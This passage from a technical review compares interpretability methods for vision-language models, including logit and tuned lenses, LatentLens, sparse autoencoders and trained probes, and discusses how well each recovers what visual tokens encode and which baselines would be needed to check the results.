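which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Belrose and colleagues chose this target partly so that the map would have no reason to learn information beyond what the model had learned, as a probe trained on outside labels might. On text models, the tuned lens predicted the next word much better than the logit lens and had less bias towards particular words.

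It did not bring the same improvement on visual tokens. Krojer and colleagues trained it on four of their models and measured the percentage of visual tokens with fitting words, averaged over layers.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
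| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

A likely reason is the tuned lens's training target, which is the model's final output. The language model learned to predict the next word well at text positions, but the VLM's training loss ignores the output at image positions, so the model isn't trained to describe the patch there. A tuned lens that imitated this output perfectly would also reproduce its punctuation and word fragments. In OLMo-7B with CLIP, the trained maps helped in early layers but lowered the share of fitting words by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31, where the plain logit lens had been working well. This could happen if the final output describes the patch less well than those layers do.

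Too little training data is another possible reason. Belrose and colleagues trained on roughly 66 million text tokens, in 250 steps of about 262,000 each. Krojer and colleagues had only about 1.15 million visual tokens, many of them similar to their neighbours. Comparing the tuned lens with the final output on new images would help separate the two explanations. If the lens matched the final output closely but still returned poor descriptions, the problem would be the training target.

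The poor results don't show that visual tokens lack a linear relationship to words. When the tuned lens is restricted to a list of class names, it is a linear classifier whose weights for class $c$ are $M_l^\top W_U[t_c]$. If the rows of $W_U$ for those names are linearly independent, as 80 rows in 4,096 dimensions almost certainly are, then any set of probe weights can be produced by some choice of $M_l$. The tuned lens could therefore match the best linear probe if it were trained on labels.

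For the same reason, a successful tuned lens would not locate the visual tokens. If someone multiplied every visual token by $A$, the trained matrix $M_lA^{-1}$ would produce the same words.

Restricting the trained map makes the result more informative. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) took vectors computed with a Jacobian lens in a vision transformer and mapped them into a language model to steer its output. A map that could only rotate the vectors kept 85% of the effect of the best regularised linear map. A rotation cannot stretch or skew a set of vectors, so the two sets must have similar shapes. Corresponding vectors can still point in different directions, as the swapped cats and dogs do.

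### Features learned from text

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers describe each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. They can use an SAE trained on a language model's hidden states for text to test whether visual tokens activate the same features as words.

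Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP to Google's Gemma-2-2b-it and trained only a linear projector between them. The language model never changed, so existing SAEs for Gemma's layers still fitted it. At each layer, the researchers measured how badly the SAE rebuilt the visual tokens,

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|h_i^{(l)} - \mathrm{SAE}_l(h_i^{(l)})\big\|^2,$$

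and what share of the features each token activated. They used 5,000 examples and compared the results with text that contained the same information as the image.

Venhoff and colleagues also checked whether the features matched the image. For each of 1,000 examples, they excluded features that were active too often to be informative and took the three that responded most strongly anywhere in the image. GPT-4o judged whether at least one feature's description strongly matched something in the image. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, and they concluded that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's features in earlier layers.

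This conclusion depends on the descriptions. In the two-dimensional example, an SAE with one feature for "cat" and one for "dog" would rebuild the swapped cat patch (0, 2) perfectly with a single feature. The error and the number of active features would both look ideal, so the mismatch would be visible only in the description "dog". A low error shows that visual tokens lie where some text hidden states lie, but those may be the wrong ones.

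Layer 18 seems late compared with LatentLens, which found fitting words for visual tokens at the input. This may be partly because each SAE was trained on text at its own layer, whereas LatentLens can match a visual token at layer 0 with a word at layer 8. If a visual token resembled words at deeper layers, LatentLens would find a match, but an early layer's SAE would reconstruct the token poorly. Norms may also contribute, because $E_l$ is not normalized by the vector's length. If a visual token's vector were ten times longer and the relative error stayed the same, $E_l$ would be 100 times larger.

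The test of the descriptions also counts images rather than visual tokens, and one patch out of 256 is enough for a success. The VLM was fairly weak, scoring 39.6% on the question-answering benchmark GQA, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Alignment might occur at a different depth in a VLM whose language model also trained on images.

Researchers have also trained SAEs on VLMs directly. *Line of Sight* used hidden states from both text and image positions in LLaVA-NeXT, so its SAEs could learn separate features for the two. Human raters examined 25 features from each of five layers and found that features in later layers more often had the same meaning in text and images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, in LLaVA-1.5, the most active features for an image and for text about the same class overlapped for most classes it examined.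 The paper calls this evidence preliminary. The overlap between unrelated classes would be a useful baseline, since some features may be active for almost any input.

### Comparing a probe's weights with word vectors

A more direct approach is to compute the cosine similarity between the probe's weights for "cat" and the word vector for "cat". The result can be misleading because the weights also have to cancel out variation that would otherwise disturb the score, so they differ from a typical visual token of the class.

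Suppose each visual token is $s(1, 0) + b(3, 1)$, where $s$ is 1 for cats and −1 for everything else, and $b$ is the brightness of the patch. If cats are as bright as other things on average, the average cat token differs from the average of the rest by (2, 0), which is the direction of "cat". But the probe needs weights such as (1, −3) to give a score of $s$ at any brightness, and the cosine between these weights and (1, 0) is only 0.32. To locate a class, it is better to compare the word vector with the difference between the averages, the kind of direction Song and colleagues computed for colours and shapes.

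Plain cosine similarity can even be a poor guide to whether two probes agree. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared probes trained to detect truthfulness in different kinds of text. It weighted the cosine by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another kind of text, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The hidden states had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100 of them, so most of the plain cosine came from dimensions that hardly affected the scores. The same formula could measure how closely a probe and the logit lens agree, by comparing the probe's weights with a row of $W_U$ and using $\Sigma$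 from visual tokens.

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compared the weights of its probes with one another to check that different datasets led to similar directions for the same concept. This tests whether the probes found something consistent, but because it doesn't involve words, it doesn't show where the shared direction lies relative to the vocabulary.

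Comparisons with words need a baseline as well. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measures the average cosine between the word direction for each of 200 class names and the visual direction for the same class. It also ranks 1,000 visual directions for each name, and the right class would be in the top ten 1% of the time by chance. The ranking is easier to interpret, because a cosine of 0.1 might be high or low depending on how similar unrelated vectors are.

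Researchers can also compare neighbourhoods, which works even if the two sets of vectors have different numbers of dimensions. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) did this with an image classifier's weights for 1,000 classes and the text embeddings of their names. If "cat" is near "lynx" and "tiger" in both sets, the sets are organised alike. However, rotating one set doesn't change its neighbourhoods, so this comparison doesn't show where the vectors lie relative to words either.

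### Testing on images what a probe learned from text

A researcher could also train a probe on text and test it on visual tokens without retraining. In the cat and dog example, a probe trained on the two word vectors would classify 100% of the visual tokens correctly in the original arrangement and 0% after the swap. If the tokens lay in the two extra dimensions, its accuracy would be no better than chance. This test distinguishes all three arrangements because the probe's weights come only from text.

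CLIP is a favourable case because its training rewards a high inner product between an image and its caption. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes CLIP's usual classification method as a linear probe whose weights come from text. The text encoder turns "a photo of a cat" into a vector, which serves as the probe's weights for "cat".

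Even in CLIP, a classifier trained on images or text can do much worse on the other. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023), a linear classifier trained on ImageNet pictures scored 0.85 on text, while one trained on text scored only 0.50 on pictures. The paper attributes the difference to its training text, which was generated from templates and too uniform to train a good classifier. Unless the training text is varied, a failed transfer from text to images is therefore weak evidence that the two occupy different parts of the embedding space.

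Visual tokens inside a language model are a harder case because no part of the VLM's loss rewards this match. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports a related test on Gemma 3 4B, using text-derived concept vectors in place of a trained probe. It averaged each image's visual tokens, centred the result, and computed its cosine similarity with the concept vectors. The similarity separated matching from mismatched concept-image pairs in the early and late layers.

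Centring can determine the result of such a test. If every visual token in the original example also contained the vector (0, 5), the cat patch would be (2, 5) and the dog patch (0, 7), and the embedding lens would label both as dogs. Subtracting their average, (1, 6), leaves (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which the lens labels correctly. A probe doesn't need centring because its bias can offset the shared vector.

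The result for Gemma does not necessarily contradict the failure of text directions in *Line of Sight*, because a small similarity, if consistent, is enough to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, while steering requires a larger one. If a text direction has a cosine of only 0.05 with the direction the model responds to, the added vector's component along that direction is just 5% of its length. The two studies also used different models and obtained their text vectors differently.

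A probe can be trained to distinguish image from text positions, but its accuracy does not show how far apart they are in the embedding space. Across 16 combinations of models and datasets, *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe separated image tokens from caption tokens with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 49.1% for shuffled labels. Near-perfect separation needs only one consistent difference. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0.1) are perfectly separable, although their cosine similarity is 0.995. The average cosine between image and caption tokens, 0.020, is better evidence of distance. But caption tokens had an average cosine of only 0.101 with each other, so a low average does not rule out close matches between an image patch and the right word.

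A probe does not directly show how visual tokens relate to the embedding space. The easiest way to compare visual tokens with words is to apply a trained image probe to word vectors, either at the input or when the words appear in sentences. If the probe for "cat" also scores the word "cat" higher than "dog", "lynx" and other names, the visual tokens and the words share at least the direction that the probe uses. This test needs no new labels, but it does not show how close the vectors are in the other dimensions.

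## What lenses miss and probes can read

A lens can only return words it has vectors for, so some of what a visual token encodes never appears in the lens's output. The words it does return may name something that isn't in the patch, fit the picture by chance, or describe information that the VLM ignores. Researchers expect probes to come with controls for memorisation, shortcuts and unused information, and lenses need similar checks.

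### Properties without a word of their own

An object's distance from the camera can take any value in metres, but the vocabulary has little more than "near" and "far" to describe it. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 10 for a cup and the second is the distance in metres. Cups at one, two and three metres have hidden states (10, 1), (10, 2) and (10, 3). If the reference vectors are (1, 0) for "cup" and (0, 1) for "far", the cosines with "cup" are 0.995, 0.981 and 0.958, and those with "far" are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29, so the lens returns "cup" first all three times. A linear regression probe, which predicts a number instead of a class, recovers the distance exactly with the weights (0, 1).

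In this example, the lens's scores contain information about distance, since the cosine with "far" rises as distance increases. But converting the cosine to metres requires fitting a rule to examples with known distances, which means training a probe.

Lenses have the same difficulty with exact position. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image positions, so specifying one takes about 9.2 bits. Combining "upper" or "lower" with "left" or "right" gives only 2 bits. The phrases in LatentLens can be somewhat more precise, but people who describe photographs don't give an object's row and column in a grid.

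Point correspondence has no reference vector because it is a relation between two visual tokens, and a lens describes each token separately. If a lens returns "ear" for both ears of a cat in two pictures, the words don't show which ear in one picture matches which ear in the other. Fu and colleagues compared the vectors directly, which can show the match. Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which builds on the logit lens. Finding evidence for a cat and for a dog does not establish that the cat is to the left of the dog, so they would need a measure defined on pairs of regions.

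### Lost or only unworded

When a lens finds few fitting words, the information may be missing or it may be in a form that matches no word. As one of several changes to the training, Krojer and colleagues gave OLMo-7B with CLIP a top-or-bottom task, which leaves both possibilities open. In the original caption model, LatentLens found fitting words for 72.3% of visual tokens.

| Change to the training | Change in share with fitting words (points) | Best five words shared with the original |
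|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| Projector with a single matrix | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Language model trained too | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Top-or-bottom task | −34.2 | 0.0 |
| Top-or-bottom task, language model trained too | −30.2 | 0.0 |

Only the change of task had a large effect. Krojer and colleagues conclude that interpretable visual tokens require a language-based task such as captioning. This is a reasonable conclusion about words, but the visual tokens may still have encoded what the objects were. To answer "Where is the dog?" in a picture with several objects, the language model has to find the dog. If it learned to do this, its visual tokens must have distinguished the dog from the other objects, even though the lens returned mostly generic words.

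A probe for object classes could test whether the top-or-bottom model's visual tokens still carry object information. The researcher would train one linear probe on the layer 0 visual tokens of the caption model, another on those of the top-or-bottom model, and a third on CLIP's output, using the same photographs and labels. CLIP stayed frozen, so both projectors received identical vectors. Similar accuracy in the two models would mean that the object information was still there but no longer matched words. If accuracy fell only in the top-or-bottom model, its projector had either discarded the information or made it harder to extract, and an MLP probe could help distinguish the two. A further probe for the object's vertical position in the picture would show whether that model had gained precision about position in exchange.

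Saved versions of the caption model suggest that a low lens score is poor evidence of missing information. After 100 training steps, the share was only 11.7%, but the projector's weights had hardly changed from their random starting values, and a random map into a larger space usually preserves most of its input. After 1,000 steps, the share was 67% in layers 0 and 1 but 17% in the deeper layers. A probe at each layer would show whether the deeper layers had erased the information or only changed its form.

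In an informal account of their project, Krojer and colleagues also describe training models to list, in order, the colours in mosaics of coloured squares. The embedding lens found surprisingly few colour words, fewer than the fitting words it found for natural photographs. If the models learned the task, the colours must have been in the visual tokens.

### Shapes and faces without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested whether VLMs handle things they can name better than things they cannot. In each example, one picture contained a marked reference, and the model had to choose the matching item from four in a second picture. They used three kinds of material:

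- Points on photographed objects, which they sorted by hand into 11,362 examples with a named part, such as a bicycle's pedal, and 11,792 without one, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame.
- Common shapes, such as stars and circles, and random curves that they call squiggles.
- Faces of celebrities the model recognised, and computer-generated faces it could not know.

They recorded the model's immediate answer and its answer after reasoning step by step. They also compared the hidden states of the marked regions and chose the option whose hidden states were most similar to the reference's. They call this method representation probing, although it uses no trained classifier. The table gives accuracies in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, where chance is 25%.

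| Material | Immediate answer | Step-by-step answer | Similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed points | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Known faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

Reasoning in words made the model much worse on squiggles, apparently because it invented descriptions of them. Comparing hidden states still matched 86.1% of the squiggles. This figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the best layer and the comparison used the items' locations, which were provided.

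Shahgir and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the visual tokens. On a star in Gemma 3 12B, it returned unrelated words such as "and" until about layer 30, then "triangle" and "pointed", and "star" at about layer 34. On a squiggle, it returned "legs". To compare whole datasets, they collected the top word for each of an item's visual tokens and measured how much the word sets $A$ and $B$ of two items differed:

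$$D_J(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For example, a star with the words "star", "five" and "white" and a circle with "circle", "round" and "white" share one of five distinct words, so the distance is 0.8. Two squiggles with "legs", "line", "white" and "legs", "curve", "white" share two of four, so the distance is 0.5. From layer 4 onwards, the average distance was larger for known shapes and faces than for unknown ones in both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The measure only compares words with each other, so two sets of nonsense words can also be far apart. This makes the late layers, where the words start to make sense, the most informative.

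In Gemma 3 12B, the similarity comparison matched 89.3% of the squiggles, while the model's better way of answering reached only 42.9%. A researcher using only the logit lens might have concluded that the visual tokens contained little about the squiggles. Like the similarity comparison, a trained probe doesn't need a word for a shape. Its labels can be "shape 17" and "shape 18", or it can receive pairs of items and predict whether they match, which also works for shapes absent from its training data.

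In a further experiment that separated word form from use, Shahgir and colleagues taught Qwen3-VL-2B arbitrary names for the squiggles, using tasks that did not involve matching them. Matching accuracy rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings as names, 70.2% with human names and 86.0% with names of ordinary objects. The distances between the logit lens's word sets rose in the same order. In Gemma 3 4B, however, random strings worked best, at 65.1%, and human names worst, at 41.0%.

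When Qwen3-VL-2B was instead trained directly on matching, with 1,000 pairs of pictures, it matched 98.7% of new squiggles and 99.4% of simple mazes, a kind of shape it had not trained on. Although the model had become better at using the shapes, the lens's word sets for them differed less than after training with ordinary names.

### Words that name something else

The logit lens can return a likely next word instead of the patch's content. For the printed word "couch", for example, it returned "potato". Someone who saw only the lens's output might think the picture contained a potato.

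Associations can mislead in the same way. In the last layers of Gemma 3 12B, the top word for the star changed from "star" to "five", presumably because it has five points, and the top word for a singer's face changed from his name to his band's. Neither new word would correctly label what the patch shows, and "five" could be mistaken for a count of objects.

LatentLens avoids next-word predictions, but its matches are skewed towards words people use in captions. Nouns made up about 45–50% of its matches and adjectives about 5%. Krojer and colleagues caution that this may reflect the Visual Genome phrases, which mostly describe objects, more than the visual tokens themselves.

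Colour words fell from 5–6% of the matches in early layers to about 3% in late ones. Krojer and colleagues take this as a sign that colour is more prominent in early visual tokens. But the share could also fall because object names move closer to the visual tokens and push colour words out of the top five matches, even if colour stays just as easy to decode. A colour probe at each layer would distinguish the two explanations.

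### How often random words would fit

GPT-5 counted a visual token as interpretable if one of five words fit, and its instructions allowed many kinds of fit. An abstract match could be an emotion, a cultural association or anything related to the region or the image as a whole. Across ten of the models, the most frequent concrete matches were "black", "white", "gray" and "brown", and the most frequent abstract ones were "foreground" and "background", all words that suit a large share of photographs.

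If each word has a probability $q$ of fitting by chance, and the five words are independent, the probability that at least one fits is

$$1 - (1 - q)^5.$$

With $q$ at 5%, this is 23%, and with $q$ at 10%, it is 41%. LatentLens's average of 68% corresponds to a $q$ of only about 20%. The calculation is rough because real sets of five words often contain near-synonyms, but it shows how much five attempts raise the score.

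A random-word baseline would measure this. The researcher could give GPT-5 five words drawn at random from the stored phrases. A stricter version would use the five words that LatentLens returned for a patch in another image, so that "white" and "background" appear as often as in the real results. Subtracting the baseline score from the real one would give a measure similar to a probe's selectivity. If the swapped words fit 30% of patches, for instance, only 38 of the 68 points would depend on the particular patch.

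Krojer and colleagues report no such baseline. The nearest substitute is the 11.7% from the barely trained projector, which they describe as near-random. But a barely trained projector may retrieve odd words that fit less often than common caption words. Swapped words might score well above 12%, since the top-or-bottom model reached 38% and most of its fitting words were generic.

Each lens also needs its own baseline, which would show how much of LatentLens's lead comes from its picture vocabulary. One set of swapped words for 100 patches at nine layers would take only 900 calls to GPT-5 per model.

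### Evidence that the model has but does not use

Even when a lens finds a specific and correct word for a visual token, the content it describes may have no effect on the VLM's answer. Krojer and colleagues say they do not know whether the content their lens finds influences the model. They tried setting 30% of the visual tokens to zero, either interpretable or uninterpretable ones, but some language models behaved strangely and they considered the results too preliminary to publish. In their tests with LLaMA3-8B, the vision encoder with more interpretable tokens also produced worse captions. LatentLens found fitting words for 77.4% of DINOv2's visual tokens and 62.3% of SigLIP's, yet the captions scored 4.46 out of 10 with DINOv2 and 6.95 with SigLIP.

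Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often a VLM has the evidence for the right answer but gives a wrong one. They used 6,074 photographs with labelled objects and asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about an object's colour, material or shape, with a list of possible answers. Their method, VELens, combines a lens with a probe. For a yellow car, it works as follows:

1. At every layer, $W_U$ ranks the vocabulary for each visual token inside the car's box.
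2. Each visual token gets a score, the fraction of words for other colours that rank below "yellow".
3. The average score over the box gives one number per layer.
4. A logistic regression, trained on labelled objects, uses these numbers to decide whether the evidence for yellow is present.

A second classifier checks for evidence of the car itself, and VELens counts the evidence as present only if both classifiers detect it. For attributes, the table compares VELens with a linear probe on the hidden states and with a method that uses only the highest probability the logit lens gives to the right word. The scores are AUCs, with LLaVA before the slash and Qwen after it.

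| Readout | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| VELens | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| Linear probe | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Highest lens probability | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.67 |

Shape words made up less than 1% of LatentLens's matches, yet both trained readouts could detect shape fairly well. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that a list of the five best words leaves out much of what the visual tokens contain. The comparison with rival words and the trained weights for each layer recover some of what is left out.

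When the VLM answered wrongly, VELens still found the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since VELens can be mistaken, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the true share $\mu$. Let $M = 1$ if VELens detects the evidence and $M = 0$ if it does not, and let $M_-$ be its result after they add noise to the object. Among the errors,

$$\mu \geq 1 - \frac{P(M = 0)}{P(M_- = 0)}.$$

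VELens found no evidence in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that this share rose to about 69% with the noise, because 1 − 0.156/0.69 is about 0.775. For Qwen the bound is 61.0%. Most errors in both models therefore seem to come from failing to use evidence in the visual tokens.

The bound assumes that when the evidence is missing, VELens detects this at least as often as it does on the noisy pictures. This may not be true. Suppose the visual tokens on a fire engine encode the kind of vehicle but not its colour. The logit lens might still rank "red" highly because fire engines are usually red, and VELens would wrongly count the colour as encoded. Noise also hides the kind of vehicle, so this mistake would be rarer on noisy pictures. If VELens detected missing evidence only 40% of the time, the bound for LLaVA would fall to 61%, and at 30% to 48%.

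Some of the errors may also come from the labels. Veikherman and colleagues merged "off white" into gray and "octagonal" into triangular to shorten the list of answers. A VLM that calls an off-white wall white is then scored as wrong, though most people would accept its answer.

They also tested the diagnosis by increasing the model's attention to the object. In every layer, they multiplied the weight that text positions gave to the object's visual tokens by about 7.4, then rescaled all the weights. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had detected the evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it made just under 5% of the correct answers wrong. The difference between the two correction rates supports the claim that VELens detects something the model can use. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so either more attention is not enough to make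 the model use the evidence, or some of the detections were wrong.

### Reading what attention passes on

Some readouts need neither trained weights nor words. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* used six tasks to test the value vectors of image positions, which attention passes on to text positions. Most of its results come from LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which uses a SigLIP encoder.

Three of the tasks required only comparisons between value vectors: outlining similar objects in a set of pictures by grouping similar vectors, matching points between two pictures, and following an object through a video. The other three were closer to probes and lenses. Separating an object from its background used a linear classifier trained on five examples, and the other two tasks compared image positions with the value vector of a class name or a description.

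The table gives the results for the three tasks without training or words. Each task has its own measure, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Task | Projector output | Best value vectors | SigLIP before VLM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining similar objects | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Matching points | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following an object | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The value vectors did better than the projector's output on all three tasks, so the language model's layers seem to make this information easier to read. Part of the gain may come from selection, because the study reports the best result among all layers and attention heads (the parallel parts of each attention step). Performance on outlining tasks peaked around layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply.

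Value vectors are closer to the VLM's answer than hidden states are, since text positions receive weighted sums of them. Accurate probe results on value vectors still do not prove that the model uses the information, because the attention weights may be close to zero or the information may not affect later layers. The study found that in 33.3% of cases on a set of art-style questions, the language model contained the right visual information but did not express it in its answer.

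### Matching the method to the question

Whether to use a probe or a lens depends on what the researcher wants to know. Neither can replace an experiment that changes the visual tokens, similar to the removal experiments Elazar and colleagues ran on BERT.

| Question | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the property there? | Trained probe, or a similarity comparison for matching patches | New images, control labels and a position baseline |
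| Is it in word form? | Lens with reference vectors from several layers | Words retrieved for a different image |
| Does the VLM use it? | Remove or change it and compare the answers | The same change in random directions |
| What has nobody thought to ask? | Lens with a large vocabulary | A probe trained on labels for whatever the lens suggests |
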